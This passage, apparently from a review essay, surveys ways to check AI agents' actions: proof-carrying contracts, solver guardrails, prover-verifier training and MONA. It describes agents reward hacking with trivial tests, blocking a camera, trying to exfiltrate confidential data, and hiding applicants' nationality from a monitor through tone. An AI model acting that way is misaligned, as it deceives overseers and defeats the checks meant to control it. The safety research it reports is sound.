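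Fidelity takes careful design. For payments, the Airlock can keep a ledger and enter each payment's limit there before asking the payment provider for a virtual card with that limit. Nobody can charge more to a card than its limit, and every card has an entry in the ledger, so

actual charges ≤ ledger total ≤ budget.

If the Airlock requested the card first and crashed before making the entry, the family could owe money that the ledger doesn't show. The argument also assumes that the provider enforces the card's limit, which the Airlock can't prove. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that before signing, the parties list each remaining assumption, the evidence for it and who will be responsible if it fails. They also propose bundling each tool with its models and proofs, so that a payment tool with a known maximum charge can be used in many contracts.

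The appointed expert is easier to fool. A hotel could tailor its description to the model, get an 8 and pass every check, because the proof shows only that the recorded rating is high enough. The parties can test the expert on misleading descriptions and limit repeated requests, but it takes experiments to find out how well it rates hotels.

Even if every assumption holds, the trip may not happen. The agent could spend 1,900 euros on the first two nights and have too little left for the third. The contract would then return the 300-euro deposit at the deadline, but the family might still owe the hotels. Contracts can also harm people who haven't signed them, for example by making a threat more credible. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sees.

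Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, and published the code. They report no trial with an agent doing real work, so it isn't known how much an agent could get done under these contracts. They recommend measuring whether contracts capture the intended task, how long proofs take to find, how many requests expire before a proof is found, and what the whole system costs compared with other safeguards. The measurements should include rejected calls, so that a system can't succeed by refusing everything.

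### Checking actions with a solver

If the rules are simple enough, the evaluator can work out for itself whether an action follows them, and the agent doesn't need to supply a proof. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The agent has to state its action in fixed fields, which an ordinary program converts into formulas. People write the rules, or axioms, in advance, and the agent can't change them. If the current state, the action and the axioms can't all be true together, the action doesn't run.

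In one test, an agent may transfer at most 500 a day, and changing this limit requires a privilege level of at least 10. The agent's level is 1. Suppose it has already transferred 300 and asks to transfer another 250. The total would be 550, which exceeds the limit, so Z3 finds no solution and the transfer doesn't run. The agent can't raise the limit first either, because its privilege level is too low.

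Wu and colleagues compared the solver with a rule checker that evaluates each call separately and with a language model acting as a judge. The table gives each method's accuracy, which appears to be the share of attacks it stopped.

| Model acting as the agent | Separate rule checks | Language-model judge | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 100% |
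| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash | 98.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 100% |

The solver raised no false alarms, but its perfect score is largely due to the test's design, because the attacks were attempts to break the same two rules that the solver enforced. Wu and colleagues call the tests illustrative. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs.

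The solver took an average of 0.44 milliseconds per check, while the judge took about 15 seconds. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the first figure covers only the solver and the second includes the time the judge spent writing its whole response. The solver is still clearly fast enough to check every transfer.

A solver that only looks for a contradiction can miss a danger when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose a transfer of 490 carries an unknown fee between 0 and 20. The solver would find no contradiction between the state, the transfer and the 500 limit, because the fee could be zero, so it would allow the transfer. But a fee of 20 would bring the total to 510. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every action has exactly one outcome. For less predictable tools, the solver would have to look for an outcome that breaks the limit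 and allow the action only if there is none, which is essentially what a proof-carrying contract requires.

In a second test, Kimi k2.5 had to move confidential data from an internal network to the public internet. The axioms marked any session in which the agent read the data and barred marked sessions from connecting to the internet. The agent read the data in the sixth round, spent the next rounds looking for a way to send it out, and gave up after the twelfth. If the defenders had forgotten an axiom about printing, for example, the agent could have printed the data without breaking a rule. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the solver can prove only that an action breaks none of the written axioms. They recommend the method for a few strict permissions that people can list, not for broad business rules.

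A solver can also guide the agent while it is still writing a tool call. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Agent-C, which steers the model away from calls that would break rules about the order of actions. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with these rules rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and its task completion rate from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. The agent loses less time to rejections because the system produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one.

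Sometimes the evaluator should not see the data behind an action, such as a customer's bank balance. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes translating rules into polynomials that equal zero exactly when the rule holds. The rule that a payment *p* matches the invoice *q* and that the account number *a* matches the listed number *b* becomes

(*p* − *q*)² + (*a* − *b*)² = 0.

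Squares are never negative, so the sum is zero only if both pairs of numbers match. Existing cryptographic methods can produce a short certificate that the equation holds. The evaluator can check this certificate without learning the four numbers. Gabbay stresses that the certificate does not show that the rule was the right one.

### Translating ordinary language into a specification

The specification, the precise statement that an action has to satisfy, is the weakest point of all these methods. Suppose a user tells an agent to ask before paying a new supplier, and somebody translates this as "every payment to a new supplier comes after a question to the user". An agent that asks, is told "no" and pays anyway satisfies this specification, so it can attach a correct proof to the payment.

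Language models can write formal specifications, but they have often written the wrong ones. Dantas and colleagues cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model translates descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a language for stating a problem's initial facts and goal. With no special training, GPT-4o wrote syntactically valid PDDL 96.1 per cent of the time, but its translation described the right problem only 24.8 per cent of the time. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2 per cent. About three quarters of GPT-4o's valid translations were therefore wrong in ways a syntax check could not catch.

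GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. Dantas and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 96.3 per cent at judging whether plans met their specifications, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But nobody had verified that the formal models it wrote for this purpose had the right meaning. The evidence is also thin in general, since Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to seven of their nine main claims about the field.

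Even a much better translator could leave errors in a long specification. If a contract has 20 clauses and the translator gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the whole contract is right is 36 per cent (0.95^20).

The parties to a contract may not notice such an error when they read the formulas. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest an assistant that drafts the clauses, explains them in ordinary language and looks for undesirable outcomes that the clauses allow. For example, it might show the customer a flight and a hotel that each meet the contract but are for different dates. The family's contract has a similar gap, because its formula doesn't require the three hotels to be in the same city. The assistant could point this out before anyone signs, though it may not find every gap.

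Writing a specification still has an advantage over judging every action, because people can review the specification once, without time pressure, and then use it for thousands of actions. Familiar tasks such as payments can share a template that many people have examined. But an error in the template affects every contract that uses it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes systems with guarantees of this kind in general terms. Such a system has a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof covering every possible input or something weaker, such as an upper limit on the probability of failure. A proof-carrying contract is a small example, with tool models as the world model and the Airlock's checker as part of the verifier.

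A natural objection is that nobody can write an accurate model of the physical and social world. An agent's email may persuade a customer, start a rumour or cause a competitor to cut its prices, and no known equations predict which. A valid proof based on a bad model can still be badly wrong about what will happen. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as still hard to construct.

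*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that a world model's predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. Rare prediction errors can matter too. Suppose a model correctly predicts the results of 99.9 per cent of 10,000 possible actions. If it wrongly predicts the best results for the other 10, an agent that looks for the best action will choose one of them.

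Dalrymple and colleagues respond to part of the objection by requiring the model to cover only the effects that matter to the specification. The model may also allow for more possibilities than can really occur. If the specification is that a document must not reach outsiders, the model of an email tool needs to record only who may receive the document. It can ignore how recipients will react, but then the proof doesn't protect against a recipient starting a rumour.

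Allowing for more possibilities also leads to false rejections. Suppose a family has 1,000 euros left and wants a hotel that costs 950. If the model allows for fees of up to 40 euros, the agent can prove that the booking is affordable. If the model cautiously allows for fees of up to 100 euros, the agent can't prove this, and the evaluator rejects the booking even if the actual fee would be 10 euros.

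The agent could also learn its model from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a program can analyse, and cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of such simplifications. The guarantee can account for a measured error, but the error accumulates with each step. If the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.1 percentage points per step, the true chance of failure can be up to 2 points higher than predicted on a 20-step task, and up to 100 points higher on a 1,000-step task, which leaves no guarantee. The measured error may also not apply when the agent does things that were rare in the training data.

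Perhaps the best reply is that people can make parts of the world easier to model. A card with a fixed limit caps the charge however the merchant behaves, and a hotel's commitment to hold a room until Friday makes availability predictable. The Singapore Consensus also notes that guarantees can cover just some parts of a system, which leaves less for people to control. This approach seems workable for payments, bookings and access to documents. It is much less promising for tasks such as negotiating with a supplier or advising a patient, where the important effects depend on how somebody responds.

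### The work of writing proofs

Proving software correct has historically taken a great deal of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved in 2009 that its code does what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools and methods.

Most of an agent's proofs would be far smaller than the kernel's. The proof that Hotel Aurora is affordable is a single comparison, which existing software can do automatically. But the kernel's developers could spend years on a proof they would use for a long time, whereas an agent needs a new proof for every call, and some calls can't wait. Somebody also still has to verify the agent's tools, model the services they connect to and write the contract, though only once.

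Ciliberto and colleagues expect AI to remove much of the effort of writing proofs, because language models can now find many formal proofs and a checker will catch their mistakes. They cite a recent project in which a language model helped develop a substantial proof of the correctness of a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. Dantas and colleagues describe AutoRocq, an agent that repeatedly revises its proofs in response to the checker and has attempted 641 theorems from a software-verification competition.

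These are encouraging signs for proofs about programs, but they don't show how often a model could prove an office agent's calls acceptable before the seat is gone or the price has changed. They also don't make the specification easier to get right. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work will probably be deciding what to prove and checking whether the tools and services behave as their formal models describe.

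## Requiring a justification the evaluator can follow

For many actions, nobody can write a formal statement of what the action must satisfy. An agent negotiating with a supplier may propose to pay 9.40 euros per part. Whether that is a good deal depends on what the supplier would have accepted, how soon the factory needs the parts and how often the supplier delivers late. An operator can still restrict such an agent by allowing only actions that the agent can justify well enough for the evaluator to tell whether they are good or bad.

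The explanation should help the evaluator tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose an evaluator without explanations accepts 60 of 100 good proposals and 60 of 100 bad ones. If persuasive explanations raise both numbers to 90, the evaluator still can't tell the proposals apart, and more bad ones run. Useful explanations might instead lead the evaluator to accept 90 of the good proposals and only 10 of the bad ones. For the parts, the explanation might cite three competing quotes and two years of delivery records, which the evaluator can look up.

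### Approval-directed agents

Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay Paul Christiano first published in 2014, describes an agent that acts on a person's judgement instead of pursuing a goal. The agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, such an agent makes the moves the overseer thinks are good, while a goal-directed agent makes the moves most likely to win, whether or not the overseer can see why.

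The approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so whichever has the weaker judgment limits the quality of its decisions. Christiano accepts this but thinks the overseer can be much stronger than a person glancing at a proposal. The agent only has to predict the overseer's rating, so one person can oversee many agents, and the agent can predict the rating that person would give after hours of thought. The imagined overseer can also have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight.

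The overseer can also rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play a chess agent should examine next, instead of the move itself. Many such decisions, each sensible to the overseer, could add up to much better chess than the overseer plays. Finally, one approval-directed agent can help people oversee a more capable successor.

The first of these replies is less useful when an evaluator has to decide whether a particular action may run. Until somebody has spent hours thinking about the action, the agent can only predict the rating they would give, and it may be wrong. Assistants and smaller decisions also help a real evaluator, but small steps that each look sensible can still add up to something the evaluator would have refused, as with the ten permitted transfers of 490 euros.

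The agent's choice also depends on how the overseer assigns ratings. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and expects the overseer to know for certain whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent crosses. Christiano suggests a very bad rating for crossing a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for excessive caution. With ratings of 0 for a collapse, 1 for a safe crossing and 0.995 for a detour, the agent takes the detour because crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99.

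### When the agent knows something the overseer can't see

Suppose the agent has read a sensor under the bridge and knows the bridge is failing, while the overseer sees nothing unusual. The overseer would rate crossing above a detour, so an agent that chooses actions by their expected ratings would cross. The owner of the SmartVault is in a similar position if the AI knows the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it.

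An explanation can solve this problem if the agent can show its evidence. The overseer can compare the sensor reading with the bridge's safe limit and approve the detour. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano's follow-up essay, therefore relies on the hope that AI systems can explain their choices nearly as well as they can make them. Explaining may take longer than choosing, but the explanation has to be rigorous enough to separate correct actions from incorrect ones.

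Christiano also has to hope that two things are true. First, with help from other agents, the overseer can evaluate explanations as if the overseer were as smart as those agents. Second, the agent cannot learn to win approval by undermining the evaluation, for example with a proposal that impairs the judgement of anyone who reads it.

Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Christiano gives the example of an agent that learns to fly a drone by trial and error. Training it on how well it flies is much easier than training it to explain why a particular motor command suits a particular situation. The operator may not need the explanation, because they can watch the drone fly. Explanations matter most when a demonstration isn't enough because the task takes years, people can't tell whether it succeeded, or the demonstration would let the agent interfere with the evaluation.

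An agent may also recognise from thousands of medical records that a patient will react badly to a drug, without being able to say how it knows. Under a strict rule, the evaluator would have to reject its warning. The evaluator could instead accept the warning because the agent has been right in 95 per cent of similar cases, but would then be relying on the agent's track record rather than a justification.

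The follow-up essay also describes a procedure for training the agent. About 99 per cent of the agent's actions run immediately. For the other 1 per cent, a second model may challenge the action. If it does, a person, with help from further agents, scores both the action and the challenge. This may teach the agent to propose actions it can defend, but it doesn't check most actions before they run. An evaluator who wants to restrict the agent would have to require a justification for every action, or at least for every action that could do serious harm.

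### Training a model to write checkable solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports OpenAI experiments on whether training can make a model's explanations easier to check. A large language model, called the prover, writes step-by-step solutions to grade-school math problems with known answers. A much smaller model, called the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

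The prover earns rewards for solutions that convince the verifier. The solutions must be correct when it plays the helpful prover and incorrect when it plays the sneaky prover. Each round begins by training a new verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, including those that fooled earlier verifiers. The prover then trains against the new verifier.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, shows how the sneaky prover's mistakes changed on one problem. The problem is to find the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the answer is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover calculated 5 times 9 as 36. By the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's age, and reached 75. The arithmetic in the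 later solution is correct, so a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the solution with the question.

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people up to 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements, leaving out four participants who did no better than chance. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training progressed. By the end of training, people judged its solutions about as well as those from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, even though the trained prover solved many more problems.

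A prover trained only to get the right answer solved even more problems, but its solutions became worse explanations. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

### The legibility tax

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover trained to be checkable solved about 60 per cent of the problems, while the one trained only for correct answers solved about 80 per cent. This gap of 20 percentage points is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to give answers that others can check. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement available from training for correctness alone, which implies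 that the starting model solved about 40 per cent.

People can accept fewer wrong answers from a less accurate prover if its errors are easier to catch, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which prover is better. Of 1,000 problems, the more accurate prover gets 200 wrong and the checkable one gets 400 wrong. At hypothetical detection rates of 50 per cent for the first prover's errors and 85 per cent for the second's, people would accept 100 wrong answers from the first and 60 from the second.

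The results also depended on the verifier's size. With a verifier one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training was unstable and produced weak provers with poor explanations. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round, and the resulting prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't understand the solutions, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They can't rule out that better training settings would have helped.

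Between these extremes, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to attack them. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier one-hundredth the prover's size. Some attacks on a verifier one-thousandth the prover's size kept succeeding until the fifth round.

This is good evidence that training can make solutions to simple problems easier to follow. It is weaker evidence about an agent's actions, because the training needs known correct answers, which nobody has for actions whose consequences people can't judge. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers will also explain itself clearly elsewhere, but they tested only one set of problems. Most adults could solve those problems, but the method is meant for work that people can check but can't do. Some researchers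 dispute how often checking work is that much easier than doing it.

The training also produces a model that is good at writing convincing mistakes. In an earlier pilot, people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over successive rounds. However, they saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or tiredness may have affected the result.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

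The prover in this experiment had to find an answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could instead reason freely while another explained the result clearly. Kim and Lee tried this by first training a solver only to get correct answers, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which received the correct answer so that it could avoid giving it, wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers.

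The table gives the accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the earlier method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. But this doesn't show how much easier the solutions became to check, and Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. They did notice that the translator's text grew shorter and more structured.

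The result for the earlier method may also overstate the tax. In Kim and Lee's version, the model had to write its proof without first working on the problem in separate text, and they acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They also used Llama 2, a small model from 2023, so the gap may be a different size in current models.

The solver was wrong on 43 per cent of the problems, and the translator had to keep the wrong answers too. Kim and Lee point out that in these cases the faithful translator has the same task as the sneaky one, which is to persuade the verifier that a wrong answer is right. They reduced the translator's reward for very convincing explanations of wrong answers. During training they could tell which answers were wrong, but an agent's operator often can't.

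A justification written afterwards can be enough to check an answer. If every step from Aliya's age to 45 is valid, it doesn't matter how the solver first found the number. The same is true of an action when the justification covers everything that matters. But a justification written afterwards doesn't show why the agent chose the action. The travel agent that preferred Hotel Belvedere for its commission could justify the booking by citing the low price and the short walk to the station. Both claims could be true, and the evaluator still wouldn't learn about the commission.

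The agent's reason for its choice matters when the evaluator can check only part of the case, because it suggests what the agent may have left out and how it will choose next time. For example, if an agent choosing a hotel cares about commissions, the evaluator should look at the hotels it rejected.

### Training on approval instead of outcomes

An agent can learn bad strategies before anyone asks it for a justification. In reinforcement learning, agents sometimes earn a high reward in ways their designers would not want, which is called reward hacking. A hack can take several steps, none of which looks harmful by itself. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid teaching agents such strategies even if nobody can recognise them.

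MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so the agent learns to maximise

reward now + all expected later rewards.

With MONA, the agent learns to maximise

reward now + the overseer's approval now.

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. If a trick only helps at the tenth step and the overseer doesn't foresee this, the agent gets no approval for the first nine.

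Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on a coding agent built on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agent first writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes a program that should pass them. Another language model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, and the program's score depends on how many of the tests it passes. The tests' score counts a tenth as much as the program's.

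Suppose thorough tests score 1.0, but the agent's program passes only 60 per cent of them. The total is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.70. If trivial tests score 0.9 and the program passes all of them, the total is 0.1 × 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.09, so ordinary training favours the trivial tests. MONA rewards the first step only by the score given to the tests, so it favours the thorough tests, which score 1.0 rather than 0.9.

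The actual agents behaved much like this. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with ordinary training and ten with MONA. The ordinary agents wrote simple tests, some of which had the same correct output, and then wrote programs that passed them without solving the problem. They earned high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agents earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

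The result depends on the overseer giving thorough tests at least slightly higher scores. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the scoring model was instructed to check correctness but probably also scored more comprehensive tests higher. If thorough and less thorough tests had scored the same, MONA would have given the agent no incentive to choose the thorough ones. The team didn't run that experiment. Lindner expects human overseers to have a similar bias, because the early steps of a hack usually look strange even to someone who can't see their purpose.

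Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has objected that people can also be wrong about the future they imagine. In his example, an overseer approves the first paragraph of an AI's book because they expect the book to sell well, but they may not realise that the finished book will be pro-AI propaganda. The approval then rewards the first step of a harmful plan. MONA doesn't prevent this, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its current step. However, it no longer gains by preparing to manipulate later approvals.

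### Two boxes and a camera

In another experiment, an agent moves around a small grid that contains two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. An intended solution of 5 steps would earn 0.95, and a hack of 20 steps would earn 1.80.

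*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for agents that used a neural network. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the task 91.5 per cent of the time and did what the designers wanted 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, it never hacked the task and did what the designers wanted 99.9 per cent of the time. These numbers confirm the published result, but Heath took them from data the MONA team had released, not from a new training run.

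The approval in this experiment was perfect because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already behaved as intended, but a real overseer makes mistakes. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in a simpler version of the task, the agent did what they wanted less reliably. Letting the agent take a few more future rewards into account restored good performance without hacking, but the hacking returned when it looked too far ahead.

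Heath replaced the perfect approval with two models trained on examples. One estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, the other how likely it was to belong to a hack, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval. In the best of these runs, the agent never hacked the task, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9 per cent of the time.

This agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so too little training may explain its poor performance. The absence of hacking isn't very reassuring either, because an agent that usually fails to push even one box into the hole might still use a higher-reward trick once it became competent. Heath describes the work as a small pilot.

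MONA can also only help if ordinary training causes the problem it is meant to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues built an auction in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but didn't keep doing it, and ended up bidding normally with both ordinary training and MONA.

### What MONA gives up

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because nobody would have approved it in advance.

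However, the agent can do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action is the total reward an expert could expect to earn afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that perfectly maximises its immediate reward plus this approval earns at least as much as the expert. The agent can choose a better action than the expert at every step, even though the approval assumes that the expert will take over afterwards. If the approval is based on a perfect player's expected reward, the agent also plays perfectly. How much performance is lost therefore depends on how well the overseer can predict which actions will be useful.

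The designers must also choose how much the agent does in one step. MONA has no effect on hacks that fit inside a single step, such as a program that lists the expected test results. In the coding experiment, a penalty for long programs discouraged such hacks. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A more capable agent can do more harm in one step, so it may need smaller steps, which take more of the overseer's time.

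In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended against using MONA for the systems of the time, because the harm those systems could do was limited and developers could still detect most reward hacking. Agents have since broken out of test environments and into real organisations' systems, which weakens the first reason. MONA also changes only what training rewards, so it doesn't stop a trained agent from taking a harmful action it learned some other way. An evaluator still has to check actions before they run.

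### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can mislead an evaluator who treats it as the justification, as MONA's third experiment shows. An agent rewrites invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects each loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor reads everything the agent writes and penalises any mention of nationality.

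Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. An agent could therefore earn more by secretly passing on the nationality, and agents given ordinary training learned to do this. They scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, yet their average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

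The agents hid the information in their tone. One applicant, a Welsh teacher with an annual income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, wanted to borrow $5,000. The agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the agent wrote that she had "very little disposable income" and that this needed careful consideration. Either description might look reasonable on its own. Agents trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using the nationality, and changing it made little difference to their results.

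The monitor may not have taught the agents to hide what they were doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent hid the information anyway. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

Hacking also returned when the researchers based the approval on outcomes. They rewarded the first step of MONA based on the decision a separate, unchanging copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent learned to influence that copy with its tone. During training, the overseer therefore has to approve a step based on how useful it looks in advance, not on how well a trial of it went. An evaluator can still use a trial run to decide whether to release an action, as long as the agent doesn't learn from the verdicts how to make bad outcomes look good.

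Written reasoning is more useful for rejecting an action than for accepting it. If the travel agent writes that it prefers Belvedere for the commission, the evaluator has a reason to reject the choice, but if it mentions only the price and the location, the evaluator can't conclude that the commission played no part. Training can also make reasoning less informative. Kirchner and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks may encourage it to hide its intentions, which is another argument for leaving the reasoning alone and translating the result afterwards. Their prover's text also became unintelligible when it was rewarded only for correct answers. In September 2026, OpenAI found that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor.

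The loan experiment also suggests that changing one fact and seeing whether the decision changes is a better test than reading the reasoning. An evaluator could run the travel agent again with Belvedere's commission removed. If the agent then consistently books a different hotel over several runs, the commission probably mattered, regardless of the justification. Each test takes extra runs, and the evaluator has to suspect the commission before testing for it.

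## Deciding what happens when an action cannot be checked

Even with sandboxes, proofs and good explanations, an evaluator will sometimes face an action it can't judge. The operator has to choose a default for these cases in advance. The agent can default to doing nothing, asking a person, falling back on a policy that people already trust, or acting within a limit on how much it may change its environment.

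Doing nothing is fine if the situation can wait, as when an email to a customer can stay unsent overnight. Asking works when somebody knows the answer and can give it in time. Following a trusted policy suits urgent situations that people have handled many times. Limiting impact suits actions with unpredictable results if somebody can cap the worst outcome, such as a trial purchase on a card with a low limit.

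### When doing nothing does harm

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's two million customer records from an old database to a new one. After 1.2 million records, it meets an unexpected format and proposes a conversion script that the evaluator can't judge. If the agent stops, the shop has 1.2 million customers in the new database and 800,000 in the old one, and software that reads only one database won't recognise customers in the other. Restoring a copy of the old database would help, but it would lose any orders that have arrived since the copy was made.

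The operator can prepare for this by having the agent move 10,000 records at a time, finish or undo each batch, and leave the old database in use until the end. The agent can then stop safely between any two batches.

A car on a motorway can't stop so easily. If "doing nothing" means holding the steering wheel still, the car leaves the road at the next bend, and if it means braking to a halt in the lane, the lorry behind may hit it. A passenger who needs ten seconds to understand the situation can't help either, because at 120 km/h the car covers 333 metres in that time. The default has to be a manoeuvre, such as slowing down and stopping on the hard shoulder, and the car must always be able to carry it out, much as a safety filter keeps enough distance to brake.

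### Asking a mentor

An agent that asks about everything saves its supervisor little work. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when an agent can ask less and less often and still avoid catastrophes, defined as mistakes that nobody can repair. The agent cannot rely on trial and error, because an untried action could be catastrophic.

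The agent faces *T* situations, one after another. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor. As *T* grows, its overall chance should approach the mentor's, while the share of situations in which it asks should approach zero.

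The first assumption is that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Let *μ*(*x*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* avoids catastrophe in situation *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action there. For some constant *L* and any two situations *x* and *x*′,

|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′).

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They place the situations on a line and divide it into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use what it learns in one section to tell which action is safe in another.

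If there are 10,000 sections, an agent that faces a million situations and asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, and guesses wrong about 450,000 times. If *L* is 1, each wrong guess has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

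The agent therefore also needs to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn from examples. For example, a mentor might refuse every loan above a fixed multiple of the applicant's income, and the agent could roughly locate the cut-off from a few answers. For cut-offs like this, the main guarantee requires some randomness in the situations, so that an adversary can't keep placing them where the agent is unsure.

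With these assumptions, the agent can learn a policy from the mentor's answers. Before taking an action the policy proposes, the agent looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If it finds one close enough, it acts. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also sometimes asks at random. The learning makes wrong actions rare, and the comparison ensures that a wrong action is only slightly riskier than the mentor's.

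*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards. Its agent eventually does nearly as well as the mentor on average, even though it can't start again after a mistake. The upper limit on the share of situations in which the agent asks for help shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)), where *T* is the number of situations and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe one. Leaving out constants, the limit over a million situations is about 3 per cent with one dimension, 53 per cent with ten and 93 per cent with a hundred. A real agent might ask less often, but an office agent's situation probably has many relevant features, so the theorem gives little assurance that questions will become rare within a useful time.

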